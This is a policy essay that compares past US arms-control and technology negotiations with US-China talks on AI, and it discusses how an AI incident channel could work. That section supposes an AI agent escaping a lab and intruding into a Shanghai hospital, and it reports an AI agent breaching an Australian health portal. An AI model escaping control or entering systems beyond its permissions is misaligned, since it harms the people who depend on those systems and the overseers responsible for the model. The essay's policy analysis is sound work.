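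The partial test ban and the germ weapons decision had two features that the Baruch Plan lacked. In each case, the president gave up nothing that his armed forces were relying on, and he did not need foreign inspectors, either because US equipment could detect cheating or because he thought he could tolerate it. Both features support the view that rivalry limits which proposals can succeed. Within those limits, arguments and advisers determined whether Eisenhower took a test ban seriously and whether anyone in 1969 asked what purpose the germ weapons served.

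### Adler's expert communities

Many political scientists would give the experts more credit. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a key role in creating nuclear arms control was played by an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works and what governments should do about it. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to learn from and depended on the specialists' theories. On Adler's account, the American government selected some of these ideas, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries eventually wrote them into their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

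Bohr's failure fits this quite well, because he had no community behind him. Secrecy kept him and Bush from acting together even though they wanted much the same thing. By 1946 the scientists had a community, and its ideas became the basis of American policy within months. But they lacked influence over the American negotiator, and nobody in Moscow both shared their ideas and could influence Stalin. Many of them also spent that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, which left less time for the treaty.

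The test ban is harder for the theory to explain. Teller and Lawrence were experts too, and Eisenhower's opinion shifted when he brought in other experts. Adler allows for this by describing the community as a collection of factions with common rivals and saying that politicians select among ideas. But if the president chooses the experts, Krasner's objection about advisers applies to them as well. Expertise also did not always favour agreement. The Geneva scientists made a full ban look possible in 1958, but better data soon made it look doubtful.

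Biological weapons are the theory's best case in Washington and its worst abroad. A small group of scientists helped to change American policy, and the idea spread to Moscow, at least on paper. But knowing about the same danger did not give the two governments a shared interest in avoiding it. Soviet biologists understood the science as well as Meselson did, and thousands of them went to work on the weapons.

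The theory seems most useful for explaining which proposals are ready when a president wants one, and why some last long enough to be considered again. It is much less useful for predicting what the president will do.

### Four cases are very few

With four cases and five features to compare, some pattern may appear by chance. Suppose that two of the four proposals succeed, and that a coin toss decides whether each feature is present in each case. The chance that a given feature is present in both successes and absent from both failures is 1 in 16. The chance that this happens for at least one of the five features is about 28%, even though none of them affects the outcome. The two features that the successful proposals share may also be due to chance, since it is easy to find such features after learning which proposals succeeded.

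Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period around the Baruch Plan as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn from how people formed their beliefs and made decisions rather than from the outcome. This is good advice because the misunderstanding between Bohr and Bush would be informative even if Roosevelt had decided to talk to Stalin.

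These are also famous cases, and a list drawn from the archives of famous decisions will make access look easier to get, and determined scientists look more influential, than they usually are. In the spring of 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to warn the White House about an arms race. Truman's staff sent him to South Carolina to see Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state and was unimpressed. Most advocates do not get even that far, and they leave no record for historians.

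### How AI differs

Governments owned the technology in all four cases. Truman could offer the world's only atomic bombs to an international authority because his government owned them, and Nixon could close the germ weapons programme with an order to the Army. A president who wants to limit American AI has to restrict companies that own the models and the data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private firms to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. That expectation may be too strong, since governments can regulate firms and took one model offline in a weekend, but it describes well the situation a president would start from.

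The commercial stakes were also tiny by comparison. In September 1944 Bush and Cherwell told Roosevelt that atomic energy would have no important industrial use for perhaps ten years. Almost nobody was selling it, so no large industry stood to lose from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Baruch's version still left mining to private business. The main organised opponents of these proposals were military services and weapons laboratories. The four cases are therefore a weak test of the view that companies decide what happens. Ozone-depleting chemicals and encryption software are a better test because companies were already selling them.

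The strategic value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who see no such plateau for AI. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on, but a president who gave up the lead in AI would have no obvious substitute.

AI's rapid progress is another obstacle to an agreement. The test ban took six years from Teller's visit to the Senate vote. At the rate McGuire gives for AI, with capability doubling every four months, six years would bring 18 doublings, or about a 260,000-fold increase. That trend is unlikely to hold for so long, but at the same rate, models would become almost three times as capable during a review as short as Nixon's, which took six months. Nuclear weapons also developed quickly. The bomb tested in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on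 Hiroshima nine years earlier. But advances in bomb design did not make explosions in the air harder to detect, so the partial ban did not need rewriting. A limit on the computation used to train a model would need regular revision, and each revision would give both governments another chance to refuse.

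## How proposals on commercial technologies fared with presidents

American companies had little to lose from limits on nuclear and biological weapons. They had much more at stake when later presidents considered restricting refrigerants, fossil fuels and encryption software, and they would also have much at stake in a cap on AI development. Companies were also central to a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to hack businesses for commercial gain, but as victims of hacking rather than as targets of restrictions.

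Economic arguments featured in all these debates, but their influence is easy to overestimate. An official who backs a proposal after reading a favourable estimate may have learned something from it, or may have used it to justify what he already wanted. The proposal may also have become more beneficial, or less harmful, to his side. The best evidence of persuasion is someone changing position while his interests stay the same.

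### A hundred dollars for every dollar spent

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Law professor Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes how American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while European governments did much less.

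In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it, but a major scientific review in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC use would deplete ozone everywhere. *There's Money in the Air*, by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), calls the hole a political trigger, if not a scientific one.

Ronald Reagan's officials also had a legal deadline. A background paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) explains that an environmental group had sued the EPA and a court had ordered the agency to propose a decision on further domestic rules by 1 December 1987. The law set a low threshold for action. American companies therefore faced new restrictions even without a treaty, but a treaty would also restrict their foreign competitors.

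Even so, the administration was badly split. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group that doubted the science and feared the cost. In February 1987 a White House staff member, Paul Gigot, warned that the administration might have to choose between penalising American industry and siding with Germany's Green Party, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). By spring the draft treaty contained a freeze on CFCs, an automatic 20% cut and a further 30% cut some years later. Hodel's group fought hardest against the 30% cut.

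In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits. Moore (1987) estimated in *Ozone Background Paper* that the freeze and the 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. He put the benefit at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million a life, and the cost at no more than $13 billion. The further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, a benefit he valued at $106 billion. It also looked worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin.

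With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 100 to 1, the benefits would still have been twice the costs even if the council had overestimated the deaths by a factor of 50.

The result depended on an ethical choice about how to weigh future generations. Many of the deaths would come decades later, and economists usually value future benefits less than present ones. A $100 benefit arriving in 80 years is worth about $45 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only $2 at 5%. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, writes that officials recognised this at the time. Once they decided to treat generations equally, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

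### Whose minds did the figures change?

The Council of Economic Advisers presented itself as a former sceptic in its talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987). It compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf and said that it had backed a treaty only after examining the data. Former sceptics are more persuasive, so the council had some reason to exaggerate its earlier doubts. But it had no obvious stake in CFCs and was an unlikely ally for the EPA.

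The departments' positions offer another clue. That month the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet group handling the issue, sent Reagan a memo listing who supported what:

| | Cut happens automatically | Cut needs a vote by treaty members | No cut scheduled yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | EPA, State, Justice, Health, Energy, trade representative, environmental council; Commerce and Defense, with one chemical exempt | Interior | White House science office |
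| Further 30% | EPA, State | Justice, Health, Energy, Defense, trade representative, environmental council | Commerce, Interior, White House science office |

Support was broad where the estimated benefits were a hundred times the costs, but thin where the margin was smaller. In February, Gigot counted the Justice Department's representative among the sceptics he admired, but by June the department backed the automatic 20% cut. This is consistent with the figures having persuaded people, but the 20% cut was already in the draft treaty, and some departments may just have been reluctant to reopen the text.

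Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. Six days later he chose to make both cuts automatic, although most departments wanted another vote before the 30% cut. The council's figures supported his choice but can't fully explain it, because those departments had seen the same figures.

Several other things may have influenced Reagan. George Shultz, the secretary of state, pressed hard for the treaty. Doctors had removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose in 1985. The Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least 50%, the total of the two steps. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told Time that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business backed the effort and that alternatives to CFCs would have a market.

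### What DuPont stood to gain

In September 1986, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them. It still saw no immediate hazard, but said nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It thought companies could introduce substitutes in about five years with the right incentives.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the reason. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so only government action could create a market for substitutes. A DuPont manager later said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle",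 as quoted in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disagrees. In Grist's *No ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says DuPont supported a freeze because of the scientific evidence, but that American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the 50% cut. They had no proven substitutes when the treaty was signed. The breakthroughs came afterwards, because the threat of regulation made companies look for substitutes.

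The two accounts can be reconciled. Maxwell and Briscoe also say that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes and wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. A company can expect to profit from new products eventually and still object to a deadline it might miss. DuPont could also afford to be wrong about the new products, because its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, or roughly 2% of its revenue.

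Scientific evidence did change DuPont's timetable. In early March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, an expert panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The council's estimate probably persuaded some undecided officials in Washington. But by then, American companies were already facing domestic rules and the largest producer had accepted some limits. Few powerful businesses supported Hodel, and he became easy to attack when newspapers reported that he had suggested hats and sunscreen as an alternative.

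### Kyoto: the same office, the opposite result

In December 1997 negotiators in Kyoto agreed that industrialised countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels, with a 7% cut for the United States. As with ozone, scientists had warned that invisible gases from many countries would cause serious and lasting harm. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

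Sunstein attributes the different outcomes mainly to the costs and benefits that Americans expected. He compares EPA estimates for the ozone treaty with figures for Kyoto that he derives from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| US benefits and costs, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Ozone treaty, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
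| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

(The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.)

If these estimates are right, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so the ozone treaty did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma. Kyoto would have returned about four cents for every dollar spent, partly because it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The reduction would have been that small largely because Kyoto left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

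But these figures cannot have persuaded the Senate, because Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000 and the Senate voted in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the text. Senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that exempted developing countries from new limits in the same period. Sunstein accepts that few senators relied on formal analysis but argues that they had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. That is plausible, though such a sense is hard to distinguish from knowledge of the industries in their own states. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, represented West Virginia, which mined a great deal of coal.

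The estimates available during the debate also differed so much that everyone could find one to like:

- The Clinton administration expected petrol to cost 4 to 6 cents more a gallon, and household energy bills to rise by $70 to $110 a year.
- The Energy Department thought petrol might rise by 52 cents a gallon and electricity by 20% to 86%.
- A study paid for by industry predicted 2.4 million lost jobs and a cost of $2,700 a year for each household.

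Clinton's economists, including the Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate that a treaty would be cheap, much as Reagan's council had told the cabinet in 1987. No senator publicly supported ratification as a result. The estimate was of little use when coal companies, carmakers and unions all expected to lose, and no large American industry clearly expected to win.

People often blame Kyoto's failure in Washington on its exemption for developing countries. The objection was sensible, because factories could move to China and keep polluting there. Yet the ozone treaty also gave developing countries a ten-year delay, which Reagan's cabinet supported unanimously. The exemption mattered more in Kyoto because compliance would have been expensive for American companies, and because Kyoto, unlike the ozone treaty, did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The exemption also gave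 senators who disagreed about climate change a shared reason to oppose Kyoto.

Most governments that accepted Kyoto targets gave up less than it seemed. Russia, for example, promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when economic collapse had already cut them to 70% of that level. A government that signs a limit on AI may similarly have made sure the limit is above anything it expects to build.

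Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that it plays down the differences between the two environmental problems and trusts cost-benefit analysis too much. Kelsey (2014) raises a different difficulty in *The Green Spiral*. Denmark and California adopted strict climate rules, which is strange if such rules are simply a bad bargain for any country acting alone. Kelsey argues that earlier, milder rules had built up local industries that profited from regulation and shrunk those that suffered from it before the stricter ones were adopted.

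### The Clipper chip and the software companies

By contrast, in the fight over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, the White House wanted the restriction and companies wanted it lifted.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to scramble phone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Use of the chip would be voluntary. But the government restricted exports of strong encryption, so an American company that wanted to sell the same secure product everywhere had few alternatives.

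The chip itself failed largely because people did not trust it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of respondents opposed it after hearing what it did. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and American customers did not want one either. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would look for another approach for computer networks.

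The export rules lasted much longer. They generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess. Even so, by 1998 a privacy group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Companies argued that foreigners would not buy software with such weak protection. One industry group forecast in 1996 that the controls could cost as much as $60 billion in sales by 2000. A later study estimated the loss to the economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years.

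Clinton's officials heard the argument about lost sales for years and made only partial concessions. In 1996 they allowed exports of 56-bit encryption products, but only from companies that promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. The FBI still wanted that access, and the argument about lost sales did not address its reasons for wanting it.

Some people without a commercial stake came to support looser rules. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency. It concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would be good for the country on balance, including for its security, because encryption also protects banks and phone networks from criminals. Officials probably found this argument more useful than another estimate of lost revenue because it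 weighed security benefits against security risks.

By 1999 the government's interests had changed too. People were shopping and banking online, so weak encryption had become a risk to far more Americans. Researchers had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, which meant the export rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from many foreigners. A majority of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules, and a federal appeals court had ruled that they violated free speech. Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. The White House agreed to loosen the rules in September, and in January 2000 it let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries.

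The companies' forecasts helped bring together software firms, which cared about sales, and civil-liberties groups, which cared about privacy, but they were not what finally changed policy. Officials yielded when the restriction no longer achieved much and keeping it had become politically damaging. Jensen Huang later made an argument like the companies', this time about Chinese chipmakers, to get his company's chips into China. Any limit on American AI would face the same objection if foreign developers could sell whatever American ones had to withhold.

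### The promise to stop stealing

For years Chinese hackers had been stealing designs, prices and negotiating plans from American companies. A private commission estimated in 2013 that intellectual property theft, much of it Chinese, cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. Such estimates helped persuade Washington to act but gave Beijing little reason to stop, since they suggested that Chinese companies were gaining a lot from the theft.

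Washington changed China's incentives instead. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies that included Westinghouse and US Steel. In April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from the thefts. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington, and the two sides negotiated through the night.

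On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. It would not have barred China's recent theft of personnel records on about 22 million people, for example, and Washington wanted to be free to do the same.

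Obama gave up very little in his 2015 agreement with Xi, because the United States already said that it did not steal secrets for its companies. In 1983, American diplomats had similarly asked other countries to ban the aerosols that the United States had banned five years earlier. European governments refused because they would have borne the whole cost. Xi also had something to lose by agreeing, but he accepted because refusing risked sanctions.

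The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it thought were based in China or working for the country, and saw their successful intrusions fall from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit, and to the publicity from American charges. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers tied to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the announcement.

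The improvement did not last. By November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. By then, Chinese intelligence officers had taken over much of the hacking from the army, and a trade war had begun.

Beijing's promise not to steal secrets depended on a believable threat of sanctions, and the trade war might have weakened it by using up penalties that Washington could have threatened. As a rough illustration, suppose stolen secrets are worth 10 to Beijing, sanctions would cost it 30, and it sees a 50% chance that Washington would impose them. Stealing is then worth 10 − 15, or −5. If Washington has already imposed tariffs for other reasons, it may have only 10 worth of punishment left to threaten. At the same 50% chance, stealing is then worth 10 − 5, or 5.

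### What would make AI more like ozone than Kyoto?

The possible harm from AI resembles ozone depletion more than climate change. Americans expected ozone depletion to cause skin cancer at home, while prominent economists in the 1990s expected most damage from warming to fall on other countries. An AI system that escaped human control would harm the United States too. Sunstein argued in a later paper that neither the United States nor China had much incentive to join a climate agreement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*. But both would have a strong incentive to prevent a loss of control over AI if both believed it was likely.

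On costs, a cap on AI development looks much more like Kyoto:

| | Ozone | Kyoto | A cap on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the United States gain by acting alone? | Yes | No | Probably not, since a Chinese company could soon catch up |
| What do leading American firms lose? | A small, stagnant business | Cheap energy or sales of fuel | Much of their expected growth |
| What happens without a treaty? | Domestic limits are likely | Little | No federal limit so far |
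| Does the treaty bind China? | Yes, after a delay | No | Yes |

For the ozone case to be the better guide, several of these answers would have to change.

**The benefits would have to exceed the costs even on a sceptic's assumptions.** Suppose a cap would cost the United States $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, about a year of US output. The cap is worth it only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3.3 percentage points. An official who expects a 10-point reduction should support it, and one who expects a 1-point reduction should not. No panel of scientists has settled which estimate is right. In 1987, the treaty would have been worth signing even if Hodel had been right about much of the science. Joint testing of AI models comes much closer to meeting that standard, because at a cost of $10 billion it would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only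 about 1 in 3,000.

**Leading AI companies would need something better to sell.** DuPont could replace a cheap chemical with an expensive one. An AI company might gain in a similar way if customers would pay much more for systems that outsiders had tested, or if a cap made its existing computing power more valuable. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell their newest models, so they would risk far more than 2% of their revenue. In Parson's account, companies developed substitutes for CFCs after governments had decided to restrict them, which is somewhat encouraging. The negotiators had also limited the risk of being wrong by letting two-thirds of the members cancel the second cut.

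**American companies would have to expect limits at home anyway.** The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argues in *Clean Air Warrior* that its lawsuit against the EPA gave the government an important reason to seek a treaty. If Congress or the courts were about to restrict AI development in the United States, companies would have a much stronger reason to want a joint cap than local votes against data centres have given them so far.

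That last route can put American companies at a serious disadvantage. After the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols on its own, European producers kept selling them for that use, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American companies lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Nine years passed between the ban and the treaty. A president could tolerate that delay for refrigerants and hairspray, but one who believes that AI will decide which country is stronger would be unlikely to accept even one year in which the United States was restricted and China was not.

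## Do small US-China agreements lead to larger ones?

The ozone treaty began in 1987 with a plan to halve CFC use, and by 1990 its members had agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely. But Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets had broken down by 2018. People who follow the AI talks between Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the incident channel will grow like the ozone treaty or break down like the 2015 promise.

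### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials held one session, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire complained that Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes both delegations in more detail. China's science ministry, economic planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies.

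The two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Beijing saw it partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, so its diplomats had good reason to raise export controls. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks and saw export controls as a distraction. Each side could therefore leave believing that the other had avoided the real issue.

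In November 2024, with nine weeks left in Biden's term, he and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting. The Geneva talks probably contributed little to this, since each side already held the policy.

Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, though China signed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while the technology advanced so fast.

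### Three summits in 2026

The talks returned with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that two days later a Chinese spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI.

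Domino Theory reports that before the formal talks began, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies. Those talks would be the first AI dialogue with China under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

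The AI dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent, Greer and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Chinese report that day, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one short sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

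Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. Both governments published the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their sentences on AI side by side. The accounts differ in several places, as do the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
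| Status in September | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent: no major operation without a human | AI should stay under human control; nothing about the military |

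Most of these differences are minor. Beijing's reply about Trump's favourite term, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, was polite but commits China to nothing. The two governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios wrote after the summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. When a foreign reporter then asked whether Beijing had given up its multilateral approach for the narrower American one, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports. Beijing therefore wants a global system for governing AI, which the White House has promised to prevent.

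In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times also quotes him predicting that as AI advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". He thus cautiously endorsed further steps, but named none beyond the testing, human judgment and warning line already on his agenda.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, reached their spoken understanding on military decisions. In the official Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. He had said much the same in Washington in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Chinese account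 does not mention that the presidents agreed on anything new.

The American version also leaves many questions open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The promise covers many more decisions than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, but it is vaguer.

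UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. In early December, public reports left it unclear whether the round had taken place. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### How an incident channel would have to work

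Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American lab and gets into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses. The channel exists so that Washington can explain what happened before Beijing decides that it is under attack. For that to work:

1. The company has to notice the escape and tell its own government.
2. Specialists have to establish what happened and decide whether it is serious enough to report.
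3. A particular office has to send its Chinese counterpart enough detail to check the story and stop the agent.
4. The Chinese office has to answer, and the two sides should review the incident afterwards.

**Company reporting** is the starting point, because the US government cannot share information about incidents it does not know about. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. American practice is discouraging. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government there, a close US ally, did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

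The threshold for a warning is hard to settle. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm both offices with trivial reports, while a high one could delay the warning until after the damage.

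One solution would be to set two thresholds, so that technical staff could exchange routine reports about smaller incidents and save urgent calls for the worst. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, also separates routine information sharing from emergency notification. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

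The staff would need to understand the AI models and the politics. On the American side, CAISI has the technical experience, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury runs the dialogue. As of mid-November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would operate the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

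The most difficult trade-off is between showing that an attack was an accident and protecting secrets. Beijing would want evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Washington could send the addresses the agent was using, a list of the machines it had entered and a way to block it, without explaining how the company trained the model. Even so, those details could reveal what the model can do or how American agencies detected the agent. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

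Self-interest will lead countries to give some warnings but not others. Suppose a warning does the sender 2 units of harm through lost secrets and embarrassment, and retaliation for a supposed attack would do it 100. The sender should give the warning if it sees more than a 2% chance that the other side will mistake the accident for an attack. The Shanghai hospital case easily exceeds that threshold. An agent that escapes a test but never leaves the company's network does not, because Beijing would never see it. Yet such near misses could teach both countries a great deal about how people lose control of AI.

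A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

### Why small steps might lead further

Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. Shared terms matter for more ambitious agreements, because negotiators cannot limit "AI that improves itself" until they agree on what counts. IAPS therefore proposes a dialogue that would begin by agreeing on definitions. It argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both find the talks useful.

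Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would be a bigger step because it would require companies to act.

Small agreements could also build trust, but how much depends on how hard they are to keep. Suppose Washington sees a 40% chance that Beijing is a reliable partner, one that keeps 90% of its promises. An unreliable Beijing would keep a hard promise only half the time. If Beijing keeps three hard promises in a row, Washington should raise its estimate from 40% to 80%. But even an unreliable government will usually keep a very easy promise. If it would do so 85% of the time, keeping three easy promises should raise Washington's estimate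 from 40% to only 44%.

Promises that require sacrifice could raise Washington's trust above the 50% it needed in the earlier stag-hunt example, while easy ones would leave it roughly where it started. An incident channel was easy to agree on because it demands so little of either side, so its existence is little evidence of whether either would keep a cap. An embarrassing warning, sent when the sender could have kept quiet, would be much stronger evidence.

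### Why they might stop here

McGuire said after the September summit that its results might already be near the most the relationship could produce, because China is still close enough behind to believe it can catch up. But he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, so he and Sisson disagree mainly about how much that confidence can achieve. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

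American institutions may also limit whether small agreements lead to larger ones. Asia Society argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Otherwise, China could make a serious proposal on testing that nobody in the US government has the authority to accept.

Some sceptics also worry that talks take the place of action. A president can reassure frightened voters by announcing a hotline, which may leave less pressure to do more. The partial test ban of 1963 had roughly this effect. It removed most of the fallout, and governments did not have a treaty against all nuclear tests ready to sign until 1996. That treaty has still not entered into force. In September Trump agreed to the AI warning line and also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, *The Straits Times* reports.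 But he had resisted guardrails before the warning line was offered, so there is little reason to think he would have accepted them without it.

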